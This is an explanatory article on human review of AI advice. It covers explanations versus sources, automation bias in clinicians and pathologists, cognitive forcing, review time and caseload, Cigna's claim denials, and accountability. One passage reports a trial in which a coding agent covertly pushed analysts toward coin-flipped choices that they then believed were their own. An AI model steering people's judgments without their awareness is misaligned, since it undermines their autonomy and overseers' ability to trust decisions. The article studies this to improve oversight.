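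The type of explanation therefore matters less than how the explanation relates to the task. A highlighted sentence from a trusted biography is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld tabulate results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. They classify the explanation as allowing verification in five of these tasks, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were available, and tasks with easily verified answers may also suit people and AI working together for other reasons.

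Some decisions can't be verified when they are made. Whether a borrower will repay depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job. Fok and Weld think it is then sensible to rely on whichever of the person and the AI is likely to be more accurate. To judge that, a lender needs validation results more than a plausible explanation about the applicant.

The correction rate and the wrongful override rate can show whether an explanation helps people verify advice. If it does, people should correct wrong advice more often and override right advice less often. An explanation that only persuades should lower both rates, because people will accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. Persuasion can still raise overall accuracy if most of the advice is right, so accuracy alone cannot show whether an explanation helped people verify the advice or only persuaded them to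 accept it.

### Experiments on explanations

Fok and Weld also worked on an influential earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. The tasks were chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people. For the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time.

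This average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right, but for the beer reviews and the law questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. For the law questions, the researchers tried better explanations, adapting those for the right answers from a preparation book and writing supporting arguments for the wrong ones, but these did no better than a confidence score.

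Bansal and colleagues also added an argument for the AI's second choice when the AI had low confidence in its first. People then agreed with the first choice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

#### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians biased AI advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using short case descriptions and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap on the X-ray showed which areas had influenced the output.

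The researchers had trained other models to make systematic errors, such as rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted bones, whose density is a clue to age, instead of the lungs. Heatmaps are meant to expose such errors, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw them, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

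Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation shows before they can use it. Someone who sees colour on a collarbone must realise that the bone is irrelevant to pneumonia and that the model's rating is therefore suspect. Specialists may not gain much from such images either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the influential regions as well raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

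#### Written reasons and separate assessments

Written explanations show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and was right for 75% of the cars, according to three automotive experts. Some participants also saw a short explanation of the advice. Others saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications, with or without an explanation for each.

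Explanations raised the share of right decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who also saw the separate assessments. Participants did better because they accepted more of the right advice. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. A person who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

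The researchers expected the separate assessments to help when the photographs and the specifications pointed to different answers, but the assessments made no difference in those cases. When the two agreed, the assessments lowered the share of errors that participants caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. Both assessments also came from the same model, so participants may have mistaken a repeated error for a second opinion.

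One recent experiment seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the rationale helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

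Their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw the rationale also got better advice. In cases where the advice was equally accurate in every format, the rationale had no significant effect. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with a rationale, and between 25% and 31% of those that came without one. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, so better checking may explain part of it, but better advice probably explains more.

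A third group of radiologists saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a brief justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their answer between 63% and 80% of the time. Only seven cases had a wrong first diagnosis, but the result raises doubts about the FDA's policy of regulating single recommendations more strictly than ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities.

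### Experiments on sources and evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. In the study, 308 US adults saw hard factual questions with answers from a fictional language model, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Links to sources raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%. When people got both, they accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, so adding an explanation cancelled most of the reduction that sources alone had produced.

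Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who clicked spent about two minutes on the question instead of one, and they corrected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

An explanation can expose an error if the error is visible in the text. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Finding these contradictions took no special knowledge, but people still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

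The table shows the results of Kim and colleagues and of Mishra and colleagues as correction and wrongful override rates. This is possible because each question had only two answers, so rejecting a wrong answer meant choosing the right one.

| What the researchers added | Correction rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Fell from 21.8% to 17.2% | Fell from 32.8% to 21.8% |
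| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Rose from 21.8% to 31.8% | Fell from 32.8% to 26.6% |
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 40.0% before, 37.7% after | Fell from 30.1% to 25.4% |
| Separate assessments (Mishra and colleagues) | Fell from 41.9% to 35.8% | Fell from 30.2% to 25.3% |

Only the sources improved both rates. But if the rates in the first two rows stayed the same, explanations would lead to more right decisions than sources once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would be right in 72% of cases with explanations and 69% with sources. Accepting every answer would make them right in 90% of cases, so a reviewer who is there to catch errors needs the sources more than the explanation.

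#### Putting the evidence on the screen

People are much more likely to read evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on claims, such as one about whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could click to open two documents in the same window. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence more often than the AI's verdict, its certainty or its explanation.

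Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw the two kinds of explanation. Neither kind significantly changed how often participants used the AI's verdict. Overall, they used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

The 36% is not comparable with the acceptance of wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, although it looks far better. In the study that produced the 36%, participants could decline a verdict without giving the right answer, and they had up to five minutes per claim. Everyone also had access to the evidence, so the study does not show how much the evidence reduced mistakes. In early trials, some people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's explanations, and the researchers changed the task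 partly to prevent this. A clinic with enough time might welcome that behaviour.

Evidence can also persuade for bad reasons. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A display should therefore identify who produced the evidence.

### Whether a language model's reasons are a basis

Xu argues that language models fail the FDA's test of independent review in three ways. First, the real basis for their output is a long calculation of which word is likely to come next, which no clinician can inspect. Any rationale they write is more output from the same kind of calculation. Second, their citations may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. Third, they usually present one confident answer without showing how uncertain it was.

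*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its answer, from plausible ones, which seem coherent to a reader. The first argument rests on this distinction, because a rationale can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model may recommend a drug because that drug appears often in its training data, then write a paragraph about kidney function to justify the choice.

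Fok and Weld reply that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People also reach conclusions by intuition and find the arguments later, and we can check those arguments without knowing how they reached the conclusion. In the apixaban case, a physician who has the label and the patient's three measurements can work out the dose and check whether 5 mg is right, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

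Taken strictly, Xu's first argument would also exclude most other machine learning, because a clinician cannot follow those calculations either. The FDA is less strict, since its recommended disclosures allow for machine learning. An unfaithful rationale might still not meet the FDA's disclosure recommendations if it lists facts about the patient that had little effect on the output.

The reply works best when known facts and an accepted rule determine the answer. It is weaker for a choice between two reasonable antidepressants, where a model could generate a fluent argument for either. If the patient's ethnicity or insurance had influenced the choice, the written reasons might not mention it, and a psychiatrist who checked every sentence would find nothing wrong. For decisions like this, the psychiatrist can consider the rationale as an argument, but evidence that the system can be trusted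 has to come from tests on many patients.

#### Quotations that don't support the claim

Xu's second argument is about citations, for which there are good measurements. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 222 clinical questions based on four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support each claim with an exact quotation from the guidelines. Most attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims. Zhang and colleagues then used another language model, whose judgments they had validated against people's, to assess whether each quotation supported the whole claim.

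Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. At that rate, an answer with three claims would have about a 48% chance of having all three fully supported, if the chances were independent.

The guidelines usually supported the claims better than the quotations did. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Its quotations mostly covered part of a claim and left out a detail, which could be the one a clinician needs. For example, a quotation that gives 2.5 mg as the reduced dose of apixaban does not show which patients should get it.

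Software could therefore check each claim against its quotation and look for a better passage before anyone sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* develops a related method, which splits an answer into individual claims and checks each one. The method addresses errors that can remain even when a model draws on reliable documents.

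Even perfect quotations can support only what the answer includes. If a model recommends a drug but leaves out a dangerous interaction, every quotation may be accurate and the advice still harmful. A language model's citations can therefore be part of the basis for a recommendation, provided they are genuine and complete enough to check, but the reviewer also needs the patient's data and some way to notice what is missing.

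### One drug recommendation, displayed two ways

Suppose the software makes the same mistake as in Xu's example. A persuasive screen might look like this:

> **Apixaban 5 mg twice daily.** Confidence: 96%.
>
> This 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation has a high risk of stroke, and the standard dose reliably protects against it. Taking weight and kidney function into account, the patient does not meet the criteria for a lower dose.
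>
> Sources: drug label, cardiology guideline, two clinical trials.

Most of this is true or at least reasonable. The one clearly false sentence contains no numbers, so to check it the clinician has to find three values in the record and the right page of the label. That might take three minutes, and nothing on the screen suggests it would be worthwhile. The 96% doesn't help unless someone has tested how often such answers are right.

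A checkable screen could make the same wrong recommendation but show what the dose depends on:

Suppose a system recommends apixaban 5 mg twice daily and shows the patient's data beside the label's dosing rule, with a link to the dosing section. The label lowers the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient is 82, weighed 58 kg today, and had a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL four days ago. All three criteria are met, so the recommended dose conflicts with the label. The display also notes that the record lacks an up-to-date list of the patient's other medicines.

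The recommendation now contradicts the table below it, and a clinician who reads both can find the error in perhaps ten seconds. Ordinary code should fill in the table directly from the record and the label, because the language model could repeat its mistake there. The same code could compare the result with the recommended dose and stop a wrong recommendation before it reached the clinician.

The clinician would still have to check for errors that code cannot detect, such as a weight that belongs to another patient. The screen can reduce this work by showing which values, if wrong, would change the recommended dose. Here the patient meets three criteria and needs only two for the lower dose, so no single wrong value would affect it. If the creatinine level were 1.3, the lower dose would depend on both age and weight, and it would be worth weighing the patient again.

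The table determines the dose but not whether the patient should take apixaban at all. For a frail patient who has bled before, that decision depends partly on whether they would rather risk a stroke or a serious bleed.

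## Arranging the review so that errors are caught

A clear display can let a pharmacist spot a wrong dose in ten seconds, but the error gets corrected only if a pharmacist looks at the display, has those ten seconds and can change the order without getting into trouble. These conditions depend on how the hospital organises the review. It has to pick the reviewers, decide whether they see the advice before or after forming their own view, and set the number of cases and the time for each. It also has to decide what happens when someone disagrees with the software and who answers for mistakes. Each of these choices can go wrong, and the hospital's own records usually contain evidence when one does.

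### Who reviews

The natural choice of reviewer is whoever knows the subject best. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. A manager who chose reviewers by counting completed tasks would therefore have favored the people more likely to produce invalid solutions.

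Experts still follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25%. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with predictions from an AI program that was highly accurate on only about half of them. The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

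The AI helped less at the 25% limit. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert switched from the correct side of the limit to the wrong side, matching an incorrect AI prediction. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, matching a correct prediction. Experts who switched sides to agree with the AI were therefore wrong more often than right, even though the estimates came closer to the truth on average.

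Rosbach and colleagues call the 7% an automation bias rate. It is lower than the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert might estimate 24% one week and 27% two weeks later, crossing the limit through ordinary variation.

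More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), those with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better reviewing, since ignoring a correct prediction also lowers it. In the two experiments described next, with physicians and with data analysts, experience didn't reliably protect against errors. A hospital should therefore treat seniority as a reason to try someone as a reviewer, then test whether they catch errors.

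Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases tends to reveal a poor choice of reviewer. If one pharmacist changes 8% of recommendations and another changes 0.5%, at least one of them is probably reviewing badly, although the figures don't show which.

### Whether to judge first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In the pathology experiment, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight in the final estimates as the expert's own earlier estimate. A common remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before the advice appears, so they have something to compare it with. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system to make people think before they can accept a suggestion.

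#### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened to each sound. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

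The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it got 9 of the first 10 recordings right, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that, and none of the last 10. In the last 10, they paired each sound with a picture of a different sound as an extra hint that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block it seemed to hurt. Physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time in that block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the rates at which physicians corrected it. Across both groups, physicians let 42% of the wrong answers stand. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports similar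 older results for mammograms, where experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

The reviewers also did badly when the AI was good. In the first block they were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%, so they must have rejected about one in ten of its right answers, or more if they caught any of its errors. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but were less accurate than the physicians' unaided answers, whose accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In every block, then, review was less accurate than the better of the AI alone and the physicians alone.

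Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly. The physicians who judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers before they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

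Some features of the experiment limit how far this carries over to a clinic. The physicians had no patient in front of them and no other test results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The last block also combined a total failure of the AI with the mismatched pictures. Real malfunctions are often subtler and so harder to notice, but physicians in a clinic would have months to notice them and would sometimes learn how a patient's case turned out.

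#### Why earlier results looked better

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing is more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people online choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing them the answer and an explanation straight away. People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

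The difference may be due to what people could do with the extra thought. Someone who stops to think about a meal can remember that rice is high in carbohydrates, but a physician unsure about a faint murmur can only replay the same recording, and the AI's bare "normal" or "abnormal" contains nothing to check. The comparisons also differed, because Buçinca and colleagues compared their designs with screens that showed explanations, which can themselves make people accept more wrong answers, while Schlicker and colleagues changed only the order.

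Chance may also explain some of it. The heart-sound groups had 24 people each, and judging first did worse only in the last ten recordings, which is too little evidence to conclude that judging first does harm. But the trial of a customized GPT-4 described earlier also showed no advantage for clinicians who went first. So far, it looks doubtful that judging first helps experts catch more errors.

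A better argument for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice is that it leaves a record of their unaided judgment. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians did better unaided, which they could tell only because one group wrote down its answers before seeing the AI's. A hospital that keeps reviewers' first answers can make the same comparison every month. Forming an independent view may also help reviewers keep their skills, but it takes time because they have to judge each case twice.

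Asking reviewers to answer before they see the software's advice can fail, usually because busy reviewers enter anything to get to the advice. One warning sign is first answers that take two seconds each or are all "normal". Another is a reviewer who gives careful first answers but switches to the software's answer every time the two differ.

#### Analysts who took on their agent's preferences

People can adopt advice without realising how much it has shaped their view. The trial of covertly assigned AI agents mentioned earlier, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, shows how this can happen. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with an AI coding agent to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

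As they worked, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of these choices, which was whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

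The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time whatever they preferred, because a coin flip decided which option it favored. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. This is another reason to doubt that committing to an answer first protects people much.

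Neither option was wrong, so this was not overreliance in the strict sense. It is sensible for an analyst to change sides after hearing a good argument. The problem is that a coin flip settled most of the analysis, but the analysts felt they had settled it themselves. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

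A coin flip also decided which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation, but this lean had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The agent's leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have stepped in after the agent had exerted most of its influence. Reviewing the choice of method before it is settled would be better.

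Removing the agent would have led to other errors. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% with it. One weakness of the trial is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Another is that they instructed the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent may do less firmly.

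The trial gives organisers of a review reason to be wary of written justifications. A reviewer's fluent reasons may come from the AI, even when the reviewer believes them. Signs of this include reasons that repeat the AI's phrases and sudden agreement on an open question among teams that all use the same model. The researchers suggest that AI agents should present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. The first seems more promising, given how readily analysts abandoned views they already held.

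### How much time each case gets

More time helps a reviewer who has something to look up, but it may not help with a judgment made at a glance. In the pathology experiment, the experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images and unlimited time for the rest. With the AI's help, they moved from the right side of the 25% limit to the wrong side in 19 of the 280 estimates made under time pressure and 19 of the 280 made without it.

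Time pressure did make those mistakes larger. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all images, experts also moved further towards the AI's prediction when they were in a hurry. This partly supports the FDA's view that haste increases automation bias, though the evidence comes from a small number of cases. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown poorly imitates the pressure of a full waiting room.

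The time a reviewer needs depends on the case and on how clearly the screen shows the evidence. An organisation should therefore time some careful reviews before it sets a schedule. It should time easy and difficult cases separately, because a schedule based on an average of three minutes leaves too little time for a case that needs ten.

Some organisations might enforce a minimum review time by disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds. This is easy to set up, but reviewers can get around it by answering emails until the button becomes active. Many reviews lasting 31 seconds would suggest that this is happening. A more general sign of rushed or inattentive review is that difficult cases take no longer than easy ones.

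### How many cases each reviewer gets

Managers usually determine how long a physician spends on each case indirectly, by deciding how many cases to send and how many physicians to employ. Those decisions can leave a physician five seconds per case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed care leaves clinicians little capacity to oversee AI, especially in poorly funded settings. Providers in those settings may also have the strongest reasons to buy the software.

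Sorting the review queue can help reviewers find problems faster. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that helps security analysts deal with emails that staff have reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's ordering of the emails was one of the main reasons for the gain in efficiency. Bono works for Microsoft, so an outside test would be welcome.

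Putting likely attacks first helps the analyst find more attacks per minute, even if they judge each email no better than before. But an attack that the agent wrongly places at the bottom may not be reviewed until the end of the day, or at all if time runs out. Shorter reviews and more frequent agreement with the software towards the end of a shift are signs that a reviewer is overloaded.

#### Cigna's bulk denials

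The best-known example of reviewers barely looking at the cases before them comes from the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna system called PXDX compared the tests and treatments on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If they did not match, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to reject 50 claims.

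Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, it would have taken 10,000 hours. To review those claims properly, the company would have needed far more doctors or far fewer claims; slightly more diligence from the doctors it had would not have been enough. The doctors were competent to judge a claim and formally had the authority to approve it, but they lacked the time and apparently were not expected to open the patient's file.

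Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but a patient can still get the bill if the insurer refuses to pay. Whether the software counts as AI has little bearing on whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

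Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and that signing off insurance claims in bulk does not meet that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

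Batches of denials in Cigna's records had nearly identical times, a clear sign of cursory review. Complaints would have been a worse guide. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal in one group of denials, so even a large number of wrong denials would have led to few appeals.

### What it costs to disagree

Accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean filling in a form, phoning a colleague and explaining the delay to a manager. Rejecting it may also carry legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This would add to the fear of blame that already discourages reviewers from overruling software.

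If disagreeing took no effort, however, reviewers could reject correct advice without much thought, and by the break-even condition even a few such overrides can cancel the benefit of review. It therefore makes sense to ask reviewers for a reason when they disagree. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* proposes this for software that helps to read prostate scans. A user who finds that the output doesn't fit the image would send the case to a radiologist and record why.

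Asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the software is a mistake, because the extra work discourages overrides. If overrides drop sharply in the week the form appears, reviewers are probably avoiding the form. Another sign of this problem is many identical entries that say "clinical judgment". It seems better to ask reviewers for one short reason whether they agree or disagree, such as the test result that decided the case.

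#### Graders who corrected the machine more

Reviewers can also overrule a machine too readily. In *Humans Monitoring AI*, Parker (2026) reports on an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded student work with the help of suggested grades. The suggestions were the same, but the researchers told some experts that they came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader.

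When a suggested grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if they believed an AI had produced it. Parker reports that a measure called the grading fairness gap was 22% larger when the suggested grade was labelled as an AI's. The proposed explanation is that experts respect a colleague's harsh grade as professional judgment but feel free to correct a machine's.

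The AI label led experts to correct the suggested grade more, which was useful if the grade was too harsh but a mistake if it was fair. Either way, the label affected students' grades even though it gave no information about their work.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse under either label, so general scepticism about AI did little to help them spot the wrong advice.

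Parker suggests hiding the source of the advice until the reviewer has made a judgment. This could work for exam papers, where a second grader needs only the first grader's mark. It is harder in a hospital, where everyone knows which screen belongs to the software and needs to see the basis for its advice. A hospital can at least check whether reviewers' corrections go mostly in one direction. In grading, for example, someone who often raises the machine's low marks but never lowers its high ones is probably applying a rule about machines, or about students, instead of checking each mark.

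### Who is accountable

In a 2024 policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, said that a physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the policy also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. There is still a good reason to hold the physician responsible, because a reviewer who will have to answer for a mistake has a motive to look for it.

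The arrangement fails when the reviewer could not have found the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because when a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame and protects everyone else, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* applies the idea to clinicians who have to catch the errors of biased diagnostic software.

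A physician who misses an obvious murmur after reading "normal" on the screen has made an individual error. But most physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the AI was getting worse overall, and one person who sees a few cases a day probably wouldn't. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can track the software across many patients and notice, for example, that it is finding far fewer murmurs than it did last month.

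When parties share responsibility, each often waits for another to act. Giving each task to a named person remedies this.

One way to check whether anyone is really in charge of the software is to ask five people on the ward who can switch it off. If they give five different answers, nobody is. If every incident report ends with a reminder to reviewers to be more careful, and none leads to a change in the caseload or the software, the reviewers are taking the blame for failures they have little control over.

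Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that an executive who relies on human review to control risk should have to show that the reviewers catch errors, and that without this evidence the review is only a formality. Neely's example of such a test is to plant known errors among the cases and see whether the reviewers catch them.

### An arrangement for one hospital service

Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend doses of anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots, and gets 80 recommendations each weekday. About 60 are routine and take two minutes to check properly. The other 20 concern patients with failing kidneys, recent bleeding or several interacting drugs, and take ten minutes each. The hospital had planned to give a pharmacist four hours for all of them, or three minutes per patient. Careful checking would actually take 5 hours and 20 minutes. The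 hospital could organise the work like this:

1. **Choose a pharmacist who knows these drugs, with a named haematologist on call.** The pharmacist can judge both the dosing rule and the patient's circumstances. The haematologist is there for questions such as whether a patient who has bled should have the drug at all.

2. **Let ordinary code check each dose against the drug label first.** The pharmacist can then spend the time on errors that code can't detect.

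3. **Pick out the difficult cases by fixed criteria.** A change in kidney function or a recent bleed sends a patient to the longer review, however confident the software is. If its confidence decided the matter, the errors it was surest of would get the least attention.

4. **Give the pharmacist six hours.** This covers the 5 hours and 20 minutes of checking and leaves 40 minutes for disagreements. If the hospital can't afford six hours, it should use the software for fewer patients.

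5. **In the 20 difficult cases, ask for the pharmacist's dose before showing the software's.** The experiments give little reason to expect that this alone will catch more errors. It does record what the pharmacist would have done, which the hospital needs in order to tell whether the software improves the decisions or spoils them. In the routine cases, the extra step would probably produce careless answers.

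6. **When the two doses differ, let neither win automatically.** The pharmacist looks again at the value that accounts for the difference and asks the haematologist if it is still unclear. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's, and a second person who hasn't yet seen either dose may notice when this is happening. With four disagreements a day, the spare 40 minutes allow ten minutes for each.

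7. **Make it equally easy to accept and reject.** Both take one click and one short reason, and managers set no target for either. The hospital also states in writing that it will support a pharmacist who departs from the software for a recorded clinical reason, which should reduce the fear of legal trouble.

8. **Let nothing go through because time has run out.** If 12 recommendations remain at the end of the session, the ward doctors prescribe for those patients as they did before the hospital bought the software. The patients get their drugs on time, and the unfinished cases show the hospital that it has too few pharmacists. If the software's doses took effect automatically, the shortage would be invisible.

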